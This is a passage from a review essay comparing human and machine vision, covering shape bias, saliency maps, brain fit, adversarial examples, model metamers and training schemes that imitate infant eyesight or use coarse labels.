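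But the mistakes differ in kind. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. An AI model sorted the errors into types, and a second model gave nearly the same share. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with others. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score for 16 correct answers rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

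People and models also did worst on different types of question. Across 19 types, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People had the lowest accuracy on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest types for people and among the hardest for models.

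The way the researchers chose the questions probably exaggerates this contrast, because they kept only those that at least one of five models had failed. A model that is good at logic will fail only on tricky puzzles, which more people will also get wrong, while a model that is bad at counting may fail on an ordinary picture of overlapping keys. The selection could therefore make logic look harder for people than it normally is. But this would happen only if the models were already better at logic than at counting, so some of the contrast must be real.

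An earlier benchmark, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026), found a much larger gap. It tested models on 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle or counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. On counting blocks, the adults scored 100% and no model scored above 20.5%.

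Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children at one school. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a difference of only about four puzzles.

The models in this test are now several releases old, and visual ability has been improving quickly. In Kelly and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Astra got 16 correct answers in a row on 74% of the visual groups, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 90%. The January gap is therefore good evidence that a model can be strong on expert-level questions while being weak on children's puzzles, but it isn't good evidence that the best current models are still that weak on the puzzles.

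### Is the difference in the machine or in the test?

Firestone argues that a difference in behaviour may not reflect a difference in what two systems know. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float. They seem to know that things fall, and may drop toys just because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone calls underlying knowledge "competence" and what a system does in a test "performance", and proposes three ways to separate them.

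One way to make a machine's mistakes more like people's is to give it human limits. Engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet a network that called it a cat now calls it a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, the alterations that fooled all of them had to be larger and added visibly doglike features. People who saw such an altered picture briefly often called it a dog too. So some of the original difference between people and networks came from the eye and not from later processing.

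In both studies of distorted pictures, a network may be using detail too fine for a person to see, particularly in a brief look. Researchers could test this by blurring the pictures as an eye does before giving them to the network, then checking whether its mistakes become more humanlike.

Another way is to give people the machine's limits. Some networks label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People wouldn't describe the patterns that way unprompted, but the networks can only choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from a few labels on that list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. The distorted-picture studies already did this, since people and networks chose from the same 16 categories.

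The video-physics study gave people and V-JEPA2 similar but not identical tests. Both answered yes or no, but people watched a second and a half of video, while V-JEPA2 received eight still frames from it. If people saw the same eight frames, their answers might be closer to V-JEPA2's. The frozen network may also contain useful information about what happens next that the readout didn't extract, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in their video study.

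Firestone's remaining proposal is to adapt the task to each system. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph showing the cockpit and a wheel, but fail abruptly if the piece shrinks any further. Networks given the same pieces got worse gradually, and researchers concluded that people recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. But the researchers had chosen those pieces by testing people. When others used pieces chosen by testing a network, the network failed abruptly too.

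The same objection applies to a recent video experiment. In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) cropped kitchen videos to the smallest region in which people could still recognise the action. When the videos were cropped further, recognition fell sharply for people and more gradually for a video network. Some of that difference was guaranteed by starting from the smallest crops that worked for people. The comparison would be fairer if it also used the smallest crops that worked for the network. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* have the opposite problem, because the researchers chose them for making models fail.

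The models in *BabyVision* had to answer in words, which may have hidden some of their ability, since a person would solve a maze by drawing a line. Chen and colleagues also let image-generating models draw their answers to 280 of the puzzles. The best one solved 18.3%, and none solved a single maze. These were different models from the ones that answered in words, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but drawing evidently didn't reveal much hidden ability.

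Firestone also describes a difference that he thinks remains after all three checks. Researchers trained nine convolutional networks on simple line drawings. The networks easily learned to detect whether two shapes were touching, or whether one was inside the other, but did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same. In one version, people needed six examples to learn the task, while the best network was no better than chance after a million.

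The researchers ruled out sharper eyesight as the cause of the human advantage. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and nobody had designed the drawings to suit people. Even ducklings can learn to tell same from different. Firestone notes that a network with a different design did learn such tasks, although inefficiently. The original networks had plenty of suitable input, so their failure came from something about the networks themselves.

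## Which features do machines use that people do not?

Comparing mistakes can show that a machine and a person do a task differently, but it rarely shows which features either relies on. To find that out, researchers change the pictures. They make two features suggest different answers, remove one feature, or look for the smallest change that alters the answer.

### Shape against texture

The picture of a cat in elephant skin comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the cue-conflict test. A CNN is a convolutional neural network, and ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs with labels from 1,000 categories. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, classified the picture as "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

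To make such pictures, the researchers used a program that keeps the contours of one photograph and repaints them with the surface pattern of another. They made 1,280 pictures from objects and textures in 16 categories, using only source photographs that all four of their networks had recognised. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked one of 16 icons. The score, called shape bias, ignores any answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture:

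shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 96%. The four networks scored between 17% and 43%, with ResNet-50 at 22%.

Texture is a reasonable thing to learn from ImageNet. The researchers also tested a network that could only use patches of up to 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain a cat's outline. For 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correct label was still among its top five guesses from 1,000 possible labels. Training on ImageNet's labels therefore does little to make a network learn whole shapes. When the researchers instead trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with misleading textures, it reached a shape bias of 81%.

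Many later models score much closer to people:

| System | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Imagen, an image generator | 99% |
| People | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 93% |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% |
| CLIP, with one phrase per category | 80% |
| CLIP, with 80 phrases per category | 57% |
| Vision-language models tested in 2024 | 53% to 74% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% |

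ViT-22B, introduced in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), was the closest match to people on this test at the time. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) reported in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* that image generators overtook it the same year. To classify a picture with one generator, Imagen, they added noise to the picture and had Imagen remove it once for each category, using prompts such as "A bad photo of a cat". They took the category whose result was closest to the original picture as Imagen's answer.

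A network's measured shape bias depends partly on how its answers are read out. The two rows for CLIP come from the same network and the same pictures. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases, and changing the number of phrases moved its shape bias by 23 points. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing only the prompt moved shape bias in vision-language models between 49% and 72%.

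### What blurring does

Imagen's score may be near-perfect because it receives pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes much of the fine texture. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test pictures before giving them to a version of CLIP with a shape bias of 60%. Its shape bias rose as they increased the blur, without any retraining.

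Blurring also made the network's mistakes on distorted pictures more humanlike. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.31 for Imagen. The best amount of blur was close to the amount in human vision when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second, as these pictures did. So part of the difference between people and networks came from a mismatch in their inputs, as a defender of the sufficiency claim would expect. But blurring can raise shape bias just by hiding texture, without making the network better at recognising shapes.

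*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested people and recent openly available models on seven conflicts between features other than shape and texture. In one, images combined the coarse detail of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People went by the coarse detail 80% of the time, while Google's Gemma-4-12B did so 44% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 60%. In another, the name of one object was printed over a picture of a different one. People chose the pictured object 68% of the time and Gemma 93%, so the printed names distracted people more than Gemma. All the models shared some human preferences, such as favouring an object in front over one behind it, but they did not all favour the same features.

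### Do the networks really prefer texture?

Two networks can both have a shape bias of 80% even if one recognises the shape in 80% of the pictures and the texture in 20%, while the other recognises them in only 8% and 2% and gives irrelevant answers to the rest. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* to show that the score does not measure how often a network recognises either feature. They also found that the score depends on which answers a network may give. When convolutional networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, on average. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted list.

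The human score has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in the test. Agreement beyond chance was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some people may therefore have relied on shape because they couldn't identify the texture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original conclusion. It points out that the repainted pictures carry over colours and bits of contour along with the texture. The texture also fills the background, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture gets more evidence for texture than for shape. The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

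Their more basic objection is that the cue a system follows when cues conflict may not be the one it depends on most in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. They tested twenty people and a dozen networks. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of what each achieved on the original photographs.

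| Feature weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |

Shuffling an image leaves its texture in place, so a network that relied on texture alone should keep most of its accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy with the finer grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, and the result is good evidence that such networks use more than texture.

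The study doesn't show that people and networks use texture equally. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about a fiftieth. By the researchers' own measures, the filter removed only about half of the texture, so a stronger one might have reduced the network's accuracy further. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates straight edges that aren't in ordinary photographs. Still, other researchers have adopted their main point. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a network with a much higher shape bias, but describes this as a change in preference rather than proof that the network relies less on texture.

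A better test of shape recognition keeps the small details the same and changes only their arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both. With nine categories, random guessing would get both right once in 81 tries.

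The best of 86 networks came close to human scores. Two vision transformers with ImageNet accuracies of 76% and 75% scored 24% and 78% on the anagrams, respectively. The one that scored 78% had learned from captioned pictures. Training on repainted photographs, which greatly raises shape bias, had little or no effect on the anagram score.

So the original texture result was partly a measurement effect. The anagram and shuffling tests still show that many networks depend more on small local features than people do, but this difference is much smaller in the best recent networks. Using different features doesn't necessarily mean having different concepts, just as recognising a friend from behind by her coat doesn't mean you think anyone who wears the coat is your friend.

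### Which parts of a picture matter?

Cue-conflict tests cover only the features researchers think to include. A more open-ended method is to ask people which parts of a photograph helped them recognise the object, then compare these with the parts a network uses.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes ClickMe, a game in which players teach a computer "student" to recognise an object by marking the parts of a photograph they find most telling. The researchers combine the marks into a map of the picture. Different players' maps agreed closely, and the marked parts helped people recognise objects more than parts that merely catch the eye.

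A network can't report what it found telling, so the researchers calculate its map. For every pixel, they work out how much a slight change would affect the network's score for its chosen answer:

importance of a pixel = size of (change in score / change in pixel)

In calculus, this is called the gradient of the score. The researchers smooth the map and measure how well it correlates with the human one.

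Suppose people rank four parts of a cat photograph in the order head, ears, body, background, while the network's order is background, head, ears, body. With *n* parts and a difference in rank of *d* for each, the rank correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 6 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 60 = −0.2

The network agrees with people about the order of the cat's parts, but it puts the background first, which alone makes the correlation negative. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides the average correlation by the agreement between people, so a score of 1 means a network matches people as well as they match each other.

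Linsley and colleagues found that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, their maps at first became more like people's. A version of ResNet-50 trained on deliberately misleading pictures matched people most closely, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps. Among networks more accurate than that one, agreement fell steeply.

The researchers think that accurate networks have learned features that help with the task but that people don't use, such as background textures, overall image statistics and written labels. Their maps from one vision transformer highlight watermarks and backgrounds. If photographs of a certain fish often carry the same website's watermark, the watermark helps to identify the fish, and nothing in training discourages a network from using it.

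This is fairly good evidence of a different strategy, but the maps have limits. Fel (2024) points out in *Sparks of Explainability* that they show which parts of an image a network relies on, but not which features it uses there. A person and a network could both rely on a cat's ears, one using their outline and the other their fur. He also found that such maps did little to help people understand networks in complicated cases. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, so training that makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes may tidy its map more than it changes its strategy. That could partly explain why the best-matching network had this kind of training.

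### The fit to monkey brains

Linsley and colleagues report a similar rise and fall in how well networks predict brain activity. In the standard test, researchers show the same pictures to a network and a monkey, and record from the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. They use some of the pictures to fit a formula that predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the network's unit activities, then test the formula on the rest.

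As networks' accuracy on ImageNet increased, they fitted these neurons better up to about 70% accuracy and worse above it. The best-fitting network at about 70% explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. This trend is based on the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, so it may not hold for a typical network.

A second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes, showed a similar pattern. Of the hundreds of networks the researchers tested, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people, fitted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, fit improved with accuracy and with the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, the researchers found no design choice, such as size, architecture or variety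 of training data, that explained the differences in fit.

Other results suggest the decline may not be general. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) averaged over eight brain datasets and found that the fit kept improving with accuracy, though more slowly among the better networks. However, its "high-accuracy" group starts at 40%, so an overall rise could hide a fall above 70%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) notes that earlier studies reached different conclusions about scale depending on how they measured similarity.

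The test may also be unable to tell a more brainlike network from a less brainlike one. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that very different networks get similar scores. The fall in brain fit may therefore be at least partly a measurement effect. Even if it reflects a change in strategy, it doesn't show which features the networks changed to, and it isn't direct evidence about concepts.

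None of this refutes the sufficiency claim, because these networks learned mostly from internet photographs rather than from anything like a person's visual experience. Linsley and colleagues suspect that more lifelike data, from moving and interactive scenes, would help. They also expect to need new ways of learning, and say that earlier, smaller attempts gave mixed results.

### Changes too small to see

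The gradient can also be used to fool a network. To make it mislabel a photograph of a panda, an attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then changes every value slightly in that direction:

altered picture = picture + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

Here ε is the size of the change, and "sign" means only the direction of the gradient matters. In a 2014 example, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to change a network's answer from "panda", with 58% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99%. The two pictures look the same to a person. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

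Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose changing any one of them by a single step shifts the balance between two answers by 0.001. If every change pushes in the same direction, the total shift is about 150. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is only about 0.4 (0.001 times the square root of 150,528). Real networks are more complicated, but this is roughly why aimed changes work when random noise of the same strength doesn't.

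Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial changes to an image make a network mislabel it because they alter patterns that really do predict the label. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only to get labels right does not discourage it from using them.

Researchers tested whether networks use features that people do not, using small photographs in ten categories. They altered each picture so that a network gave it the label of the next category on the list, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the new labels were wrong, with every cat labelled "deer" and every dog labelled "frog". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the network had learned the features that people see, it would have called cats deer and got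 almost everything wrong. It was right about 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers instead chose each picture's new category at random, which made the visible features useless rather than misleading, a new network scored about 63%.

The new networks could have learned this only from the tiny alterations, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. This helps explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another. But some adversarial examples just exploit flaws in a particular network. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled one network but not others, and networks trained on these pictures didn't learn to recognise ordinary photographs.

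Altered pictures can influence people too. The earlier experiments, which used a model of the retina, showed people the pictures only briefly. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues gave people more time to compare two altered versions of a photograph. They asked, for instance, which version looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed no cat. People felt that they were guessing, but they chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. This happened even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

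People therefore seem somewhat sensitive to the same patterns, but the patterns have far less influence on what they see. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models with faint stripes and noise and found that they tended to be less sensitive to low contrast than people are, so sharper eyesight alone does not explain why the patterns affect networks more.

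The relabelling experiment is the clearest evidence so far that networks can use a strategy largely unavailable to people, but it doesn't show whether their concepts differ from ours. If the patterns are clues to the same category that people have in mind, a network can misclassify a panda because of misleading patterns and still have the same concept of a panda as we do.

### Pictures that only a network recognises

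Adversarial examples look the same to people, but a network responds to them differently. A model metamer, by contrast, is a picture that produces almost the same activity in part of a network as another picture does, even though people see the two as different. The word "metamer" comes from the study of colour, where a pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light can look identical to a person although they are physically different.

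Jenelle Feather and colleagues made such pictures for *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023):

1. They gave a network a photograph, such as one of a bear, and recorded the activity in one of its layers.
2. They gave the same network a picture of random noise.
3. They adjusted the noise, again by following a gradient, until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer as the bear did.
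4. They checked that the network also gave both pictures the same label, then asked people which of 16 categories the new picture belonged to.

People could usually recognise metamers made by matching an early layer. Metamers from late layers often looked like meaningless patterns, and people did little better than guessing. This happened with convolutional networks, transformers, networks trained without labels, and networks with a reduced preference for texture. It also happened with networks that recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

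Metamers are to be expected. ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 values in a picture to 2,048 numbers just before it chooses a label, so many different pictures must end up with nearly the same numbers. A network must also ignore some differences, such as the position of each hair, to recognise bears. If it ignored only the differences that people ignore, its metamers for a picture of a bear would look like other bears.

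The search starts from noise and stops at the first good match, so it favours strange pictures that a camera would almost never produce. It therefore can't show how much of what the network classifies as a bear is nonsense. But the network's late layers contain no sign that anything is wrong with these pictures. The network puts the bear and the pattern in the same group, which a person wouldn't do even after a long look. This is the best evidence of a different concept among the findings about unfamiliar features, though the difference may rarely matter for ordinary photographs.

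Other networks usually couldn't recognise the metamers either, including networks trained on the same photographs. People were more likely to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. Much of what makes these groupings strange therefore seems to come from the individual network rather than the photographs it was trained on.

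## What besides the inputs must match for a machine to see as people do?

Networks trained on the same photographs usually can't recognise one another's metamers, so the photographs alone don't determine what a network learns. To find out what else does, researchers change one part of training and hold the rest fixed. Some have degraded the photographs early in training to mimic weak eyesight. Others have left the photographs unchanged and either changed the labels or added guidance from people.

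### Starting with a newborn's eyesight

A newborn's vision is blurred and nearly grey, and misses faint differences between light and dark. Most networks get sharp, full-colour photographs from the start of training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, gave networks a slower start. They combined decades of measurements of human eyesight, from birth to age 25, into a schedule they call a developmental visual diet. As training goes on, the network's simulated age rises, and a program alters every photograph to suit that age:

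1. It blurs the photograph. Eyesight of 20/600, roughly a newborn's, means seeing at 20 feet what a normal eye can see at 600. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the blur has a standard deviation of about 9 pixels at that level and 0.3 pixels at normal adult eyesight.
2. It removes faint contrasts. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine, each with its own strength. The program deletes the patterns that are too weak for someone of that age to see.
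3. It fades the colours by mixing the photograph with a grey copy of itself.

The second step uses a threshold that falls with age:

threshold = power of the strongest pattern × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here *t* is the age in months and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how much a newborn misses, and λ controls how quickly the threshold falls. If β is 0.0001 and C is 0 at birth, the network initially misses every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. By the time C reaches 0.5, the threshold has at least halved.

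Lu and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on 1.5 million altered photographs in 565 everyday categories and another on the same photographs without the alterations, then tested both on sharp pictures. On the cue-conflict test, where an object's shape and texture match different categories, the network trained on unaltered photographs had a shape bias of 34%. Training with the strongest version of the alterations raised this to 90%, compared with 96% for people.

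The effect on accuracy depended on how long the poor eyesight lasted. The strongest version simulated one month of aging with each pass through the photographs. The mildest simulated four months, so the poor eyesight ended sooner. The mildest version had a shape bias of 70% and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than a network trained only on sharp images, at 65% against 63%. A version in between reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. Across the settings tested, accuracy tended to be lower when shape bias was higher.

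Wolff and colleagues blurred the test pictures, which may have raised shape bias partly by hiding the texture. Here the texture was fully visible during the test, so training must have changed which features the network favoured.

Contrast mattered much more than blur, which most earlier attempts to imitate infant vision had concentrated on. Shape bias was 85% with contrast, blur and colour together, 73% with contrast alone, 44% with blur and colour, and 41% with blur alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that an object's overall outline mostly consists of strong patterns and its texture of weak ones, so a network that can't detect weak patterns has to start with outlines.

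The order of the simulated ages also mattered. In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled them, so that a newborn's view might come straight after a teenager's. The network still got the same mix of altered photographs overall, but from about 20 simulated months onwards its shape bias was markedly lower than with the natural order. This is hard to explain if the alterations work only by adding variety, but it fits the idea that what a network learns first influences what it learns later.

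Lu and colleagues also tested for shape in another way, which is useful because shape bias is an unreliable score. They used pictures of scenes, such as a market or a forest, whose parts form the shape of something else, such as a cat or a teapot. A network trained with the strongest diet named the hidden shape 36% of the time, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs reached only 14%, despite its high shape bias. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now several generations old, scored 15% and 21%.

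The diet also helped against adversarial examples. At the strongest setting of the sign-of-the-gradient attack, accuracy was 40% with the middle version of the diet and 17% without it.

The schedule only loosely follows human development. The researchers tried 48 combinations of settings on a smaller collection of photographs and picked three, one of them for its high shape bias. They then used the same settings on larger collections and other kinds of network without further tuning, and shape bias rose every time. The effect is therefore probably real, but the settings were chosen partly for their results, which doesn't happen with an infant's eyesight. The networks also learned from labelled photographs that someone had framed, and went through them 300 times. Labels don't seem to be essential, since the diet also raised shape bias in self-supervised networks.

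Poor eyesight may not count as an input. A camera in a nursery would record the same light that reaches a baby, and the blur comes from the baby. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements combine the effects of an immature retina and an immature brain. They changed the learner if "inputs" means light. But if it means the signal that the rest of the brain has to learn from, they matched the inputs more closely, and the machine became more humanlike as a result.

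### The same start on a child's own video

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tried a similar start with video instead of photographs. The video went from blurred to sharp and from nearly grey to full colour in five stages, and the networks had no labels during this training. The researchers changed the training objective as well as the pictures, by training the networks to give similar codes to neighbouring frames, as in the chick studies.

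The researchers first trained the networks on videos in which a camera circles a single object, then tested them on pictures degraded by effects such as noise, blur and bad weather. Lower error scores are better. With the colour stages alone, in the natural order, the error was 84.8. It rose to 87.3 when the researchers shuffled the stages and to 94.1 when they reversed them. Full colour throughout gave 90.8, so reversing the stages was worse than having no schedule. Combining the colour stages, the blur stages and the link between frames reduced the error to 72.0.

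The researchers then used about 35,000 frames from S, one of the SAYCam children, which is roughly two hours of video at five frames a second. The first 30% of training imitated infant vision and the rest used normal pictures. These are the results for one convolutional network:

| Test | Infant start | Shuffled start | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the child's video | 63% | 56% | 55% |
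| Objects in internet photographs | 75% | 72% | 75% |
| Which of two things is nearer | 69% | 62% | 64% |
| Shape bias | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| Objects shown as black silhouettes | 41% | 51% | 54% |

Guessing would score 50% on the distance test and 33% on the silhouettes. The infant start clearly helped with the child's own surroundings and distance. It did not help with internet photographs and made this network worse at silhouettes, though the silhouette test covered only three kinds of object.

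Cai and colleagues seem too generous in describing their networks' shape biases as humanlike. Across the four kinds of network they trained on the child's video, shape bias ranged from 19% to 45% with the infant start and from 19% to 41% with standard training. They calculated it slightly differently from Lu and colleagues, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, but people score far higher on any version of the test. The networks' scores were probably low partly because the training schedule had no contrast step. Without that step, Lu and colleagues' diet raised shape bias only to 44%.

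*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) also reports that training convolutional networks on blurred pictures before sharp ones makes them better at handling corrupted ones. There is some evidence from people as well. Children born with cataracts, who first see clearly after an operation, can later have trouble noticing changes in how the features of a face are arranged. They may have needed the blurry stage, but they also missed a period of ordinary vision, which alone could explain the trouble.

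These results support a weaker form of the sufficiency claim, that a closer match to human inputs tends to make a machine more humanlike. But Shi and colleagues gained nothing by copying the eye's blind spots, and contrast mattered much more than blur, so someone trying to match a human's inputs can't tell in advance which details are worth matching.

### Eight labels instead of a thousand

In the experiments on infant vision, the pictures changed. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, kept the pictures and the network the same and changed only the labels. Networks usually learn ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include many breeds of dog. Mehta and Bonner replaced these with a few very broad groups, which they made without naming anything:

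1. They gave all the photographs, about 1.26 million, to a network that was already trained, such as CLIP, and recorded its code for each one.
2. They found the direction in which the codes varied most, which statisticians call the first principal component. They split the photographs at the median along this direction, with half on each side.
3. They made two more splits in the same way, along the directions with the next most variation. Each photograph then had one of two values on each of three splits, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups.
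4. They trained a new network from scratch to predict a photograph's group.

The groups were large and varied, each containing 94,000 to 221,000 photographs when the codes came from CLIP. A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information, while one with 1,000 carries up to about ten.

Mehta and Bonner compared the new networks with people using representational similarity, which measures how far two systems agree on which items are alike. It doesn't require individual neurons to match individual units. For example, people might rank a lizard and a dog as the most similar pair, then the lizard and a leaf, then the dog and the leaf. If a network's codes put the lizard closer to the leaf than to the dog, but the dog and the leaf are still the least similar pair, the ranks differ by 1, 1 and 0, and the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / 24 = 0.5. The real comparisons used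 every possible pair from sets of up to 5,000 pictures.

The study used brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes, recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys, and 4.7 million judgements from about 12,000 people. For each judgement, a person saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. Networks trained on as few as eight groups matched or beat the 1,000-category network on similarity to brain responses, in both people and monkeys. They matched the human judgements clearly better than that network did, and better than every larger network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. The improvement was broad, with the eight-group network closer to people on 82% of the 1,854 kinds of object.

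Training on a hundred times as many pictures didn't make up for the difference in labels. A network trained to sort 10,000 photographs into eight groups matched the human judgements better than one trained to sort about a million into 1,000 categories.

The usual labels may do worse because of how training penalises mistakes. The penalty for calling a beagle a collie is the same as for calling it a teapot, as long as the network gave "beagle" the same probability in both cases. So the labels don't directly train the network to place beagles closer to collies than to teapots. It may do so anyway because beagles and collies look alike, but dogs and fish don't, so visual similarity won't help the network place them close together.

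Training on broad groups doesn't help if the groups are based on the wrong properties. Mehta and Bonner also shrank each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and split the photographs in the same way, using raw pixel values instead of a network's codes. Networks trained on these groups matched brain responses less well than an untrained network did. Raw pixels vary most in properties such as brightness and contrast, so a white dog on snow could end up in the same group as a snowy street, and a black dog at night in another. A network can predict such groups by measuring light and dark, without learning anything about dogs.

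Training the same network on the same pictures either beat the usual method or did worse than no training at all, depending on the labels. This is the most direct evidence here against the strong form of the sufficiency claim, because the images can't explain any of the difference in results.

A defender of the claim could reply that labels are inputs too. Children hear people name things, and CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so groups based on its codes may reflect human knowledge. Mehta and Bonner accept that the three-bit limit applies to the label, not to the knowledge used to create it. But they got similar trends with groups based on DINOv3, which learned without labels. They also made eight groups by hand, sorting things by whether they are natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and found indoors or outdoors. These groups did as well as the 1,000 categories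 on human brain responses and better on the similarity judgements, though slightly worse than the groups based on CLIP.

Infants' brains already respond differently to several categories at two months, so infants probably don't learn their first broad categories from words. Mehta and Bonner suggest that other parts of the brain, such as the thalamus or the amygdala, might send the visual system a crude signal about what kind of thing is in view. This is speculative, but if it is right, children learn partly from a teaching signal inside the brain, which a camera could not record.

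An eight-group network also lacks much of what people can do. People can make both broad and fine distinctions, but nothing in the network's training requires it to tell a beagle from a collie. The researchers suggest teaching the broad groups first and the finer ones afterwards.

*Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults* (Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs for the same number of passes but with different objectives. One, a version of CLIP, learned to match photographs with captions. The other, SimCLR, learned to recognise altered copies of the same photograph. CLIP's representation captured part of children's electrical brain activity that SimCLR's did not. The study had only 27 children and 48 pictures, and the researchers call this comparison exploratory.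 CLIP also received the captions, so the inputs weren't quite the same.

### Correcting where a network looks

A more direct way to make a network humanlike is to train it on human behaviour. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used the maps from ClickMe, the game in which players mark the most telling parts of a photograph. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty to ordinary training:

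loss = labelling error + λ × sum of (network's map − human map)²

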